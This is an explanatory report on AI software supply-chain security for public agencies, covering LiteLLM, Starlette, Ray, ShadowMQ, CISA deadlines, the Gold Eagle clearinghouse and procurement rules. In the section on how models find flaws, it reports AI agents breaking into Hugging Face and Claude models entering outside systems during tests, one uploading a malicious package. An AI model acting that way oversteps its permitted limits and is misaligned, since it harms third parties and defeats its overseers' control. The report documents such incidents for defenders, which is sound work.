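CISA listed another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-59822, on the same day as the Starlette flaw. According to GajShield, in one type of login, the gateway's MCP service could treat a sender as logged in even if the key was invalid. The fix came in version 1.84.0, so users on version 1.83.7 needed to update again.

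Agencies that get LiteLLM inside a vendor's product also depend on the vendor's timetable for fixes. The version numbers of Red Hat's corrected images for its OpenShift AI platform appear to be build times. If they are, Red Hat built the image for release 3.3 on 24 June, two days after CISA's deadline for the first flaw. An agency on that release could then have met the deadline only with a temporary measure, such as blocking access to the two test functions.

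### Code copied between model servers

A large model may run on several machines that have to exchange messages. In November 2025 Oligo disclosed that several model servers handled these messages in the same unsafe way because their developers had copied the code from each other, a pattern it called ShadowMQ.

Oligo had first found the problem in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. Llama Stack received messages through a messaging library called ZeroMQ and loaded them with pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads. Anyone who could reach the right network port could therefore send a message that took over the server. Meta switched to JSON, which holds only data. Oligo later found nearly identical code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and SGLang, another popular model server. According to a comment in SGLang's file, the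 code was adapted from vLLM.

When the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack became public as CVE-2024-50050, a scanner at an agency running SGLang would have reported nothing. The agency's component list would have included SGLang and the Python package for ZeroMQ, but the advisory named Llama Stack, which the agency did not have. An advisory for ZeroMQ would not have helped either, because the messaging library worked as documented. The mistake was in a few lines of each project's own code.

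Each copy therefore needs its own CVE before version matching can find it. vLLM's is CVE-2025-30165 and TensorRT-LLM's is CVE-2025-23254. Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve had the same code, and Microsoft had not fixed it when Oligo published its findings.

Static analysis is better for finding copied code. A single rule that flags wherever a program loads pickle data from the network would find every copy. CISA's advice to list copied code in an SBOM would also help, but an agency can apply a static analysis rule without waiting for suppliers to disclose what they copied.

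vLLM's copy is also a good example of why a correct match may not matter. The unsafe code belonged to an older engine and ran only when an operator spread a model over several machines. By the time of the advisory, vLLM used a newer engine by default, and the maintainers decided not to repair the old one. Most operators who had a vulnerable version had the unsafe lines on disk but never ran them.

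### Predictions and evidence of attacks

An agency with thousands of open findings needs a way to rank them, and AI tools for finding flaws are pushing that number up. Severity scores show how bad an attack would be, while two other measures indicate whether an attack is likely.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a CVE in the next 30 days. It is a statistical model trained on past attacks, and it gives new estimates daily. If 1,000 flaws each had a score of 2%, attackers would be expected to try to exploit about 20 of them within 30 days.

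The scores for LiteLLM's command flaw show how late the model can respond to a new flaw in specialised software. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) showed an estimate below 1% in May, before the KEV listing. SIRP's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) showed 4.12% around 10 June, two days after the listing. The estimate later reached 53.7%, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42271 (GCVE-0-2026-42271)*. Most of the increase came after CISA had announced that attacks were under way, when a prediction was no longer much use.

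The Starlette flaw had an EPSS score of 2.1% on the day CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting it. Most flaws score close to zero, so this was higher than about 80% of all CVEs, but a fixed cut-off of, say, 10% would have excluded it. EPSS is more useful for ranking the many flaws with no known attacks than for deciding that one of them is safe to ignore.

The KEV catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already exploited, so it produces few false alarms, but some organisations are attacked before a flaw is listed. It is also incomplete, because CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. The last condition may explain why the CVE for Ray still had no KEV entry in December 2025, after two large attack campaigns. An agency that fixed only the flaws in the catalogue would have left its Ray clusters open to attack.

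### CISA's deadlines for federal agencies

CISA's June 2026 directive, *BOD 26-04*, sets each deadline by the four factors described earlier: KEV listing, public exposure, automation and degree of control. CISA publishes its assessment of each CVE, but each agency has to work out whether its own systems are publicly exposed. The table condenses the 16 possible combinations of factors from CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*.

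| Listing and exposure | Partial control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, not automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days and forensic check |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
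| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next major upgrade | 60 days | Next major upgrade | 60 days |

The table does not include the CVSS score. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, confirms that agencies must follow these deadlines from 7 December 2026. The directive covers civilian agencies and exempts national security systems and certain Defense Department and intelligence agency systems. CISA has urged state and local governments to adopt it too.

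The forensic check is included because installing an update does not remove an intruder who is already inside. According to Inside Privacy, the recommended schedule calls for staff to identify the affected systems within two hours of the KEV listing, save the contents of memory before installing the update, and produce a report within 72 hours. Saving memory first matters for an AI gateway because restarting it to install a new version would erase anything an attacker had left running in memory.

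A deadline can change if the server's circumstances change. For example, an agency that takes a server off the internet moves it to a lower row of the table, which may give the agency more time to install the patch.

The law firm Wiley Rein calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). It also points out that the guidance does not address flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws with no patch. The second gap matters for AI software because of Ray's missing login and the vLLM engine that nobody will repair. Attackers reportedly took 36 hours to exploit LiteLLM's database flaw, which makes the three-day limit look less extreme.

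### A worked triage of three findings

Suppose an agency's scanner reports three findings on 7 December 2026. A public chatbot that answers permit questions uses an old version of Starlette. On the internal network, a gateway runs LiteLLM 1.83.0 and a research cluster runs Ray 2.8.0.

| | Chatbot (Starlette) | Gateway (LiteLLM) | Cluster (Ray) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | CVE-2026-48710 | CVE-2026-42271 | CVE-2023-48022 |
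| Severity score | 6.5 | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| EPSS | 2.1% (September) | 53.7% (June) | Not needed, as attacks are well documented |
| In KEV | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publicly exposed | Yes | No | No |
| Automatable | Yes | No | Yes |
| Control gained | Partial | Total | Total |
| Deadline | 3 days | 14 days | 60 days |

Ranking the findings by deadline reverses their order by severity score. The chatbot comes first because the public can reach it and attackers are known to use the flaw. The due date in the KEV catalogue would have been too late here. CISA set it 14 days after listing Starlette, but the table allows only three days for an exposed server.

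The team should then check whether an attacker can reach the vulnerable code (its "reachability"). According to the security company Corgea, the Starlette flaw is dangerous only in programs that base a security decision on the rebuilt address. A proxy in front of the chatbot might also reject malformed Host headers before they reach Starlette. A developer can check for such decisions and such a proxy in an afternoon. If the chatbot has no login and no restricted pages, an attacker may have nothing to bypass.

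That would be a good reason to assign the best engineer to the gateway instead. It would not extend the deadline, because reachability is not one of CISA's four factors. The rule is blunt, but a team under pressure can easily convince itself that code is unreachable, and updating a library is often less work than proving it doesn't need an update.

The gateway's 14 days depend on an attacker needing a key, so the team should check which version of Starlette the gateway has. If it is older than 1.0.1, an attacker on the internal network may be able to run commands without a key, and could presumably automate the attack. The same row of the table then gives three days and a forensic check. A scanner that handles each CVE separately will miss this and report 14 days for LiteLLM and, because the system is not exposed, 14 days for Starlette too.

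For Ray, 60 days seems too long. Anyone who gets into the agency's network, perhaps through the gateway, can run code on the cluster and read whatever data the researchers keep there. The agency gains nothing by waiting, because there is no corrected version to wait for. It can restrict access to the job interface with a network rule now and turn on the token login when it upgrades to version 2.52.0 or later. The rule may take less time than either of the other repairs, which is a good reason to do it first.

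## Flaws found by AI: the US Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The scanner in the triage example could report three flaws only because someone had already published them. AI models can now search source code for unreported flaws, and in 2026 they found such flaws much faster than people could fix them. The US government responded with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of these flaws and tries to get the most dangerous ones fixed first.

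### How a model finds an unknown flaw

This kind of search needs the code itself, which version matching does not, and preferably a closed test environment where the model can run the program. The model looks for places where outside data enters the program and works out what the programmer assumed about that data. It then writes an input that breaks the assumption and runs the program on it. A crash or a leaked password is evidence of a real flaw, and the model can describe how to reproduce it.

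This method can find mistakes that fixed rules tend to miss. LiteLLM's command flaw, for example, came from a missing administrator check on a function that started a program. A static analysis rule can flag the line that starts the program, but that line was supposed to be there. A model that reads the neighbouring functions could detect that this one lacks the administrator check they have.

An AI search for software flaws is never complete. Two runs on the same code can produce different findings, and a model may report a flaw that a check elsewhere in the program already prevents. Native GPU libraries supplied without source code are harder to examine, and the search cannot detect backdoors in model weights.

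Models with these skills also need close confinement. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while being tested, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by the evaluator METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

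### More reports than repairs

Anthropic publishes a dashboard of flaws that its models have found and people have confirmed. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* reports that in July 2026 the dashboard showed nearly 1,600 confirmed flaws, of which 97 (about 6%) had a patch. Its author, Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, also writes that the dashboard had been stuck at 27 fixes since 22 May. The figures of 97 and 27 are hard to reconcile, and an outdated dashboard would undercount repairs. Even so, most of the confirmed flaws were probably still open. The count covers one company's reports and is not specific to AI libraries.

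Repairs are slow because a maintainer has to understand the flaw, write a fix that doesn't break other people's programs, and release it. Every user then has to install it. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they told Cybersecurity Dive that AI-generated reports had overwhelmed them, though some were startlingly accurate. Attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes, while the security company Mandiant found in March that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits, as Cybersecurity Dive reported in August.

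### The executive order and the July launch

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the national cyber director. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, could join voluntarily. The clearinghouse was to stop participants from scanning the same software twice, confirm the flaws they found, and coordinate repairs.

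The order also directed CISA to help agencies, local authorities and small operators such as rural hospitals get access to "covered frontier models" where appropriate. These are AI models whose hacking ability passes a threshold in classified tests, and the NSA's director decides which ones qualify. Developers can choose to give the government access up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this arrangement as a compulsory licence.

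The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, and said the clearinghouse was already receiving and ranking flaws. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury houses it, with support from CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. The White House said open-source and infrastructure companies helped build the system but didn't name them. Anthropic has said it would take part.

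### From a report to a patch

Anyone can report a software flaw through VINCE, a website that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs with the government. For example, a bank's security team might use an AI model to find a flaw in a Python library that many AI servers depend on, then report it there.

CISA and the Treasury launched Gold Eagle's software in August, according to ExecutiveGov. It helps to check whether the flaw is real and whether someone has already reported it. Automated tools then rank the report and pass it to CERT/CC, the institute's coordination centre, which can contact the library's maintainers and agree on when to publish. Once there is a fix, Gold Eagle is meant to send the details quickly to software vendors, federal agencies and infrastructure operators.

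Removing duplicates could be especially useful for AI software. A centre that had received reports about two of the ShadowMQ model servers might have recognised the copied code and warned the other projects before attackers noticed.

Two weeks after Gold Eagle's launch, the law firm K&L Gates pointed out in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) that the administration had not explained how it would rank flaws or keep reports confidential.

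Gold Eagle also can only coordinate repairs, not order them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). CISA's deadlines can force a civilian federal agency to install an existing patch, but there may be no patch if a library's only maintainer is a volunteer with no free time.

### The arguments for and against Gold Eagle

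The government argues that defenders waste effort when many teams scan the same popular programs and nobody examines the rest. The government also knows more than most companies about which flaws foreign intelligence services and criminals are likely to want. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, told GovCIO Media & Research (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*) that shared findings would particularly help local governments, which often can't look for flaws themselves.

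Moussouris doubts that coordinated scanning will achieve much, because researchers outside the programme will keep scanning whatever they like. She thinks a more realistic benefit would be to stop federal agencies from duplicating each other's scans. That would still be useful, because many agencies run the same libraries.

Experts disagree about whether confirming flaws is still a problem. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Moussouris writes that people still do most of this work. Both may be right, because a company with a strong model and skilled engineers can filter its own findings, but a volunteer who receives a stranger's report still has to check it.

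Moussouris also argues that no central body can rank repairs correctly for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency at once. She counts two or possibly three of the four factors in CISA's directive as specific to each organisation. Her count seems slightly high, because CISA publishes its own assessment of every factor except public exposure. But the Starlette flaw supports her broader point, because it was harmless in some programs but let strangers take control of LiteLLM gateways.

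The staff shortage looks like the most serious objection. Moussouris says CERT/CC can't afford enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Taking in reports faster would then only lengthen the queue. A database of unrepaired flaws is also an obvious target for spies and criminals. CISA's own record adds to this concern, because it left cloud keys in a public GitHub repository for six months.

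Other critics object to the choice of the Treasury. It may have been chosen because large banks were among the first users of Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, but researchers and maintainers have worked with CISA and CERT/CC for years. Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, would prefer to rebuild CISA and thinks the private sector is already doing the job well. The Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, and Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat appeared at about the same time as Gold Eagle and overlap with it.

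Companies may hesitate to report a flaw that has no fix, for fear of a lawsuit or an investigation. A 2015 law protects them when they share certain security information, but Congress had extended it only until 30 September 2026. Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) advised participants to look for other protection, such as a contract, in case the law lapsed.

### CISA's role and its access to Mythos

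CISA was slow to get access to the kind of model that Gold Eagle was set up to deal with. In April 2026 it had no access to Mythos and had lost more than a third of its staff, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that the agency received full access to an early version around the second week of June, but without clear instructions from the White House on how to use it.

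By July, a CISA team was running Mythos on federal source code in a pilot project. Tarre (2026), in *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code*, cites a Reuters report that the model had already found multiple vulnerabilities. This directly benefits agencies, because flaws in code they write for their own use rarely appear in public lists.

Agencies can also lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to security. In late June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). An agency that relies on one company's model for code reviews needs another way to do them.

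In September, CISA announced a move to VINCE-NT, a new version of its reporting platform with more automation (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*). CISA also stopped publishing its weekly lists of new flaws. Geller (2026) links that decision to the large number of AI-generated reports in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*.

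CISA's political position remained weak. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), published on 2 November, experts warned that the president's new AI task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA, which had been absent from public discussion of the group. Later that month the White House said it was reorganising its cyber policy and operations after a leadership shake-up, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026). The incident in the headline affected the Treasury's financial crime unit and has no known connection to Gold Eagle, but it shows that the department holding the clearinghouse is a target.

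### Emergency patches: PHP and the NSA

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

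Even without a leak, releasing a patch starts a race between attackers and defenders, because attackers can study the fix. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Defenders seem to have done well in those five days, though it is hard to tell how much of that was due to fast patching and how much to the difficulty of the attack.

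Rushed patching can also cause problems. In mid-November the NSA suffered an outage, one of several at large organisations that week. The US director of national intelligence attributed it to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, according to the Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). The government said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. The director's explanation is plausible, but it comes from one official and includes little detail about what went wrong.

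A patch can easily break an AI server, because serving software, PyTorch and the GPU libraries often work together only in certain versions. An agency can reduce the risk by installing the patch on one server first, sending it some ordinary requests, and keeping the previous container image ready to restore. If that takes too long, the agency can block access to the vulnerable function while it tests. A three-day deadline leaves time for such a trial only if the team has prepared it in advance.

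### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

AI can also show that a certain kind of flaw is absent. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares this with seL4, an operating system kernel whose verification took 20 person-years.

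Such a proof begins with a precise statement about the code, for example that it never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for its data. Code that does so can let an attacker take over a machine. Claude writes a chain of logical steps from the code to the statement, and a separate program checks every step, so users don't have to trust Claude's reasoning. They still have to trust the checker and agree that the statement describes what they need.

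The advantage over testing is the number of inputs a proof can cover. An input of just 100 bytes has 256 possible values for each byte, which gives:

256¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10²⁴¹ possible inputs

One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips (a type of processor) cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Testing could cover only a tiny fraction of those inputs.

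| Method | What it examines | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|
| Version matching | Names and version numbers | No listed component has a known, published flaw |
| AI code search | Source code, often with test runs | This model found nothing in this attempt |
| Machine-checked proof | Source code and a precise statement about it | The statement is true for every input it covers |

The proof in the RISC-V example doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several threads (sequences of instructions) at once. A proof about memory errors would also have missed LiteLLM's command flaw, because the gateway handled memory correctly but gave the wrong people permission.

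A proof also applies only to the code that the checker examined. If the maintainers change the library, someone has to run the checker again and perhaps repair the proof. If an attacker publishes a poisoned release under the library's name, as happened to LiteLLM, the proof of the genuine code remains valid but does not cover the package that users install. An agency that wants to rely on a proof therefore has to build the library from the proved source, or confirm that its supplier did.

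## Purchased AI services: what governments can require of suppliers

An agency that buys access to a hosted model usually receives only the model's answers, sent over the internet. The supplier keeps the weights, libraries, container images and build pipeline, so the agency cannot scan them and must rely on what the supplier discloses. How much the supplier discloses depends on the contract and the law.

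### What the agency can scan and what it has to ask for

An agency that buys an AI service can still check the parts of the system it runs itself. A benefits agency that sends claimants' letters to a hosted model, for example, can scan its own application and the client library that sends the requests. The malicious mistralai package of May 2026 was such a library. The agency can also examine its connectors, the programs that let a model search a case database or send an email, and remove permissions they don't need. It can search its settings for exposed keys and for options that let the supplier keep the letters, and it can test any web page or gateway it has put on the internet.

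A government can also ask the model the same questions every week, which may reveal that the supplier has changed the model, though not what changed. It needs the supplier's permission to test the supplier's own servers for weaknesses.

| Part | What the agency can check | What it needs from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Answers to its own test questions | The exact version, dates of changes, and who trained or modified it |
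| Libraries and serving software | Its own client library | An SBOM of the running service and notice of exploited flaws |
| Build pipeline | Its own pipeline | An outside assessor's report on access, keys and signing |
| Connectors | Code and permissions | A list of outside services that receive the agency's data |
| Internet-facing systems | Its own pages and gateway | Results of recent security tests |

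An SBOM lists a hosted service's components at one point in time. A supplier that installed the malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 on 21 October 2026 and replaced it by that evening could provide accurate SBOMs for 20 and 22 October, and neither would list it. An agency therefore also needs the right to ask whether any of the supplier's machines installed a particular version between two times. The supplier can answer only if it has kept its build logs, so the contract should set a minimum period for keeping them.

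### The eight-country guidance

The joint guidance on AI supply chains lists ten "key questions" for buyers about the five groups of components. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) led the work, with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance came out in October 2025 and was last updated in March 2026.

The table shortens these questions. The right-hand column is not part of the guidance. It gives examples of answers that an agency could check.

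| Component | Questions | An answer the agency could check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Where does it come from, and is it of good quality? Has anyone tampered with it? What limits the damage if it leaks? | A list of sources, with a hash of each dataset |
| Models | Is the saved file safe? Has anyone altered the model? Does it hide malware? Can it cope with unusual inputs? | The file format, the hash, and test results that name the method |
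| Software | Do libraries and tools add vulnerabilities? | An SBOM and repair times for recent serious flaws |
| Infrastructure and hardware | How does the supplier limit the ways in? | Test results showing that outsiders can't reach internal services such as Ray |
| Third-party services | How does the supplier avoid risks from others' poor security? | The names of subcontractors that handle the agency's data |

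Under the guidance, organisations should require an SBOM and an AI bill of materials, "or equivalent documentation", which it does not define. They should also use weights-only loading and choose file formats that cannot run code. The Australian Cyber Security Centre writes that these methods rarely have significant downsides. That is true of most new models but too optimistic for older ones, because PyTorch's weights-only mode rejects many legitimate pickle files.

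Organisations should also keep a registry of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved, and repeat the process for each new version. With a hosted model, this works only if the supplier offers fixed versions, not only aliases.

Some of the advice is hard to apply to large language models. For example, the guidance suggests rebuilding a model from its published components and comparing checksums. A buyer could do this with a small classifier, but few agencies could afford to train a large model again, even if they had the training data.

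It also suggests compressing or fine-tuning a model before use, which can break up malware hidden in the weights. However, a backdoor trained into the model may survive, and the agency would need to record a new hash for the altered file.

The guidance recommends testing at the start and at intervals, but does not specify the interval or a pass mark. It warns that someone could tamper with the data used for comparison, and acknowledges that the effectiveness of security tools can be hard to verify, leaving users to assess them. Suggested contract terms include audit rights, limits on using the agency's data for training, and a clear division of responsibilities. The guidance also says suppliers should report vulnerabilities and incidents "upon discovery", but gives no deadline in hours and no sample wording.

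Under the guidance, organisations should set priorities from their own risk assessments. This flexibility is reasonable in guidance for eight legal systems, but two agencies could follow the guidance fully and still request very different evidence from the same supplier. The guidance is also not binding, so a supplier can refuse these requests unless a law or contract requires it to respond.

### US rules for civilian agencies

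The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets purchasing rules for federal agencies through memoranda. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) contains the strongest testing terms and applies to contracts from tenders issued since the end of September 2025. These contracts must let the agency evaluate the AI system regularly and require the supplier to provide the access and time for independent tests. The agency has to use its own test data, which the supplier should not be able to see, because the supplier could otherwise prepare the system for those questions.

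If the supplier does the testing instead, the agency must obtain results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, where practicable. The contract also can't stop officials from sharing test results within the agency.

Other useful terms are optional. OMB encourages agencies to require suppliers to restore the previous version if a new one performs badly, and tells agencies to consider requiring notice of new features. For a hosted model, these terms may matter as much as the right to test, because the supplier can replace the version the agency tested. The memorandum does not require an SBOM or a vulnerability scan. It also does not cover common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text, so an agency could acquire a lot of AI without using any of these terms.

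A second memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies buying a language model to request an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. These are meant to help agencies check that the model is truthful and politically neutral. None of the four has to identify software libraries or disclose security flaws. Under the memorandum, agencies should also avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

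Agencies may ask for more, including whether any training took place outside the United States and whether a reseller has fine-tuned the model. Both answers would help trace a possible backdoor. But many agencies buy through resellers, and OMB warns that less information is available the further a supplier is from the developer.

Agencies now have more freedom on software security in general. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) ended compulsory supplier attestations on 23 January 2026. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of software and hardware, and they may include a right to an SBOM in their contracts. In a footnote, OMB advises agencies buying a cloud platform to specify an SBOM of the "runtime production environment", meaning the software that is running.

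A hosted AI system also needs an authorisation to operate. FedRAMP reduces the work by letting agencies reuse one security assessment of a cloud service. The provider supplies evidence about access control, patching and other matters, then continues to report vulnerabilities after approval. The assessment can cover the servers that store the weights, but approval doesn't prove that the weights are free of backdoors. Approval also applies only to the service assessed, so the same model from another host needs its own assessment.

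The newest terms come from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government. According to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA's AI clause took effect on 19 October and covers products in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data. Contractors must use their best efforts to check their subcontractors, and must show compliance through subcontractor attestations and records of those checks. They must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. This duty doesn't cover every exploited flaw, so an agency that wants all of them reported should ask for that separately.

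The clause overrides a supplier's conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click. GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing regulation, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), so the wording could still change.

### AI security in US defence law

The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence act, goes further than the civilian rules because it covers models as well as software. It requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for AI suppliers and then make it a contract requirement. The framework must cover source code, model weights, training data and the software used to evaluate a system. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, should give protection similar to that of national security systems.

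Most of this concerns theft and tampering. A supplier could meet strict rules on who can open the weights file and still deliver a model that learned a backdoor from poisoned data. The act lists data poisoning among the risks to address but doesn't specify a test for it.

Section 1513 also sets no deadline for the framework. It required only a progress report to Congress within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. The framework was supposed to build on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which defence contractors show that they protect sensitive information. *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors* (Singsit, 2026) reports that in July the department suspended the scheme's second phase, due in November, after concerns about the burden on small contractors. A task force is now reviewing the scheme (SecurityInfoWatch, *DoD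 Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*, 2026). AI suppliers may therefore have to wait for stable requirements.

The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) binds the Department of Defense itself. It required a policy by mid-June 2026 on threats such as malicious model files, tampering and supply-chain attacks, and a report by 31 August on current practice, including the use of unauthorised AI software.

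Congress is considering further duties. A bipartisan Senate bill would have the defence secretary create reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A House Armed Services Committee draft of the 2027 defence act includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

### The EU and the United Kingdom

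The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must send a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and ENISA, and manufacturers must also inform affected users.

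Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then need an SBOM that covers at least the top-level dependencies, which is less than the full list CISA now recommends. They must keep it for the authorities but don't have to give it to customers, so a public body that wants a copy has to ask for one in the contract.

The Act sets duties for open-source software according to who supplies it and why. A volunteer who publishes a library without making a business of it has no duties as a manufacturer. A foundation that gives lasting support to software intended for commercial use has lighter duties, such as having a security policy and cooperating with the authorities. A company that sells a product, such as an AI gateway for a ministry, has the full duties, even if volunteers wrote most of the code. It must check the components it includes and can't pass its duties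 on to the maintainers of a component such as Starlette.

The Act has two gaps for AI. It covers a cloud service if a product cannot work without it and the product's manufacturer is responsible for it, but it generally does not cover a stand-alone hosted service. Many hosted models are therefore outside its scope, though other EU security rules may apply to the provider. The Act also defines software as computer code, so it is unclear whether a file containing only model weights qualifies.

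The EU's AI Act covers models more directly. High-risk systems, such as those that decide who is eligible for benefits, must resist attacks, including poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained models. Providers must document their security measures. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a European agency that wants this documentation will generally have to get it through a contract.

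Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to provide documentation to companies that build on their models, with exceptions for some open-source releases. Developers of the most powerful models must also protect them against cyberattacks.

The UK's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, but more precise than the eight-country guidance about who should do what. Under the code, developers should publish hashes of the model components they release. An organisation should record why it uses a poorly documented model, and run its own evaluations before relying on someone else's model. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on the code, and then a European standard, EN 304 223. A public body can make the standard binding on a supplier by citing it in a contract, which also gives the body a list of requirements to check.

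| Rule | Who is bound | Evidence from the supplier | Applies from | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB, software security | Federal agencies | Whatever each agency decides to require | 23 January 2026 | Not mentioned |
| OMB, AI purchasing | Federal agencies, with exceptions for intelligence and national security | Access for tests, or detailed test results | Late September 2025 | Tests of behaviour only |
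| OMB, language models | Federal agencies, except for national security systems | Four kinds of document | 11 December 2025 | Agencies should avoid demanding them |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services used by federal agencies | Security assessment and continuing reports | Before approval | Storage only |
| GSA clause | Contractors and some subcontractors | Attestations and records of checks | 19 October 2026 | Covered mainly by rules on origin and control |
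| Defence act, section 1513 | Defence AI contractors | Not yet settled | No fixed date | Included by name |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers selling in the EU | Reports of exploited flaws, later an SBOM for authorities | September 2026 and December 2027 | Unclear for weights alone |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Mainly providers, with some duties for users | Technical documentation | December 2027 or August 2028 | Included |
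| UK code and ETSI standard | Nobody, unless a contract cites them | Hashes, documentation and test results | Available now | Included |

### One form for every supplier or a decision by each agency

The attestations that OMB ended in January 2026 were signed statements about how a company develops its software. A producer had to sign a common form before an agency could use certain software. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* explains that the government introduced the form after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders put malicious code into updates of a network management program that many federal agencies used.

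OMB now describes the system as "unproven and burdensome" and argues that it rewarded compliance over real investment in security. It also criticizes the forms because they didn't account for insecure hardware and diverted agencies from working out what they needed. OMB instead wants each agency to set requirements that match its own risks. For example, an agency that runs a chatbot about park opening hours doesn't need the same evidence as one that handles tax records.

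A common form, though, lets a supplier answer once and lets agencies compare the answers. A small agency gets the same promises as a large one, without needing lawyers or engineers to write its own requirements. Under the new approach, suppliers may face different demands from different agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). A company with limited staff may then spend more time on paperwork than it did with the common form.

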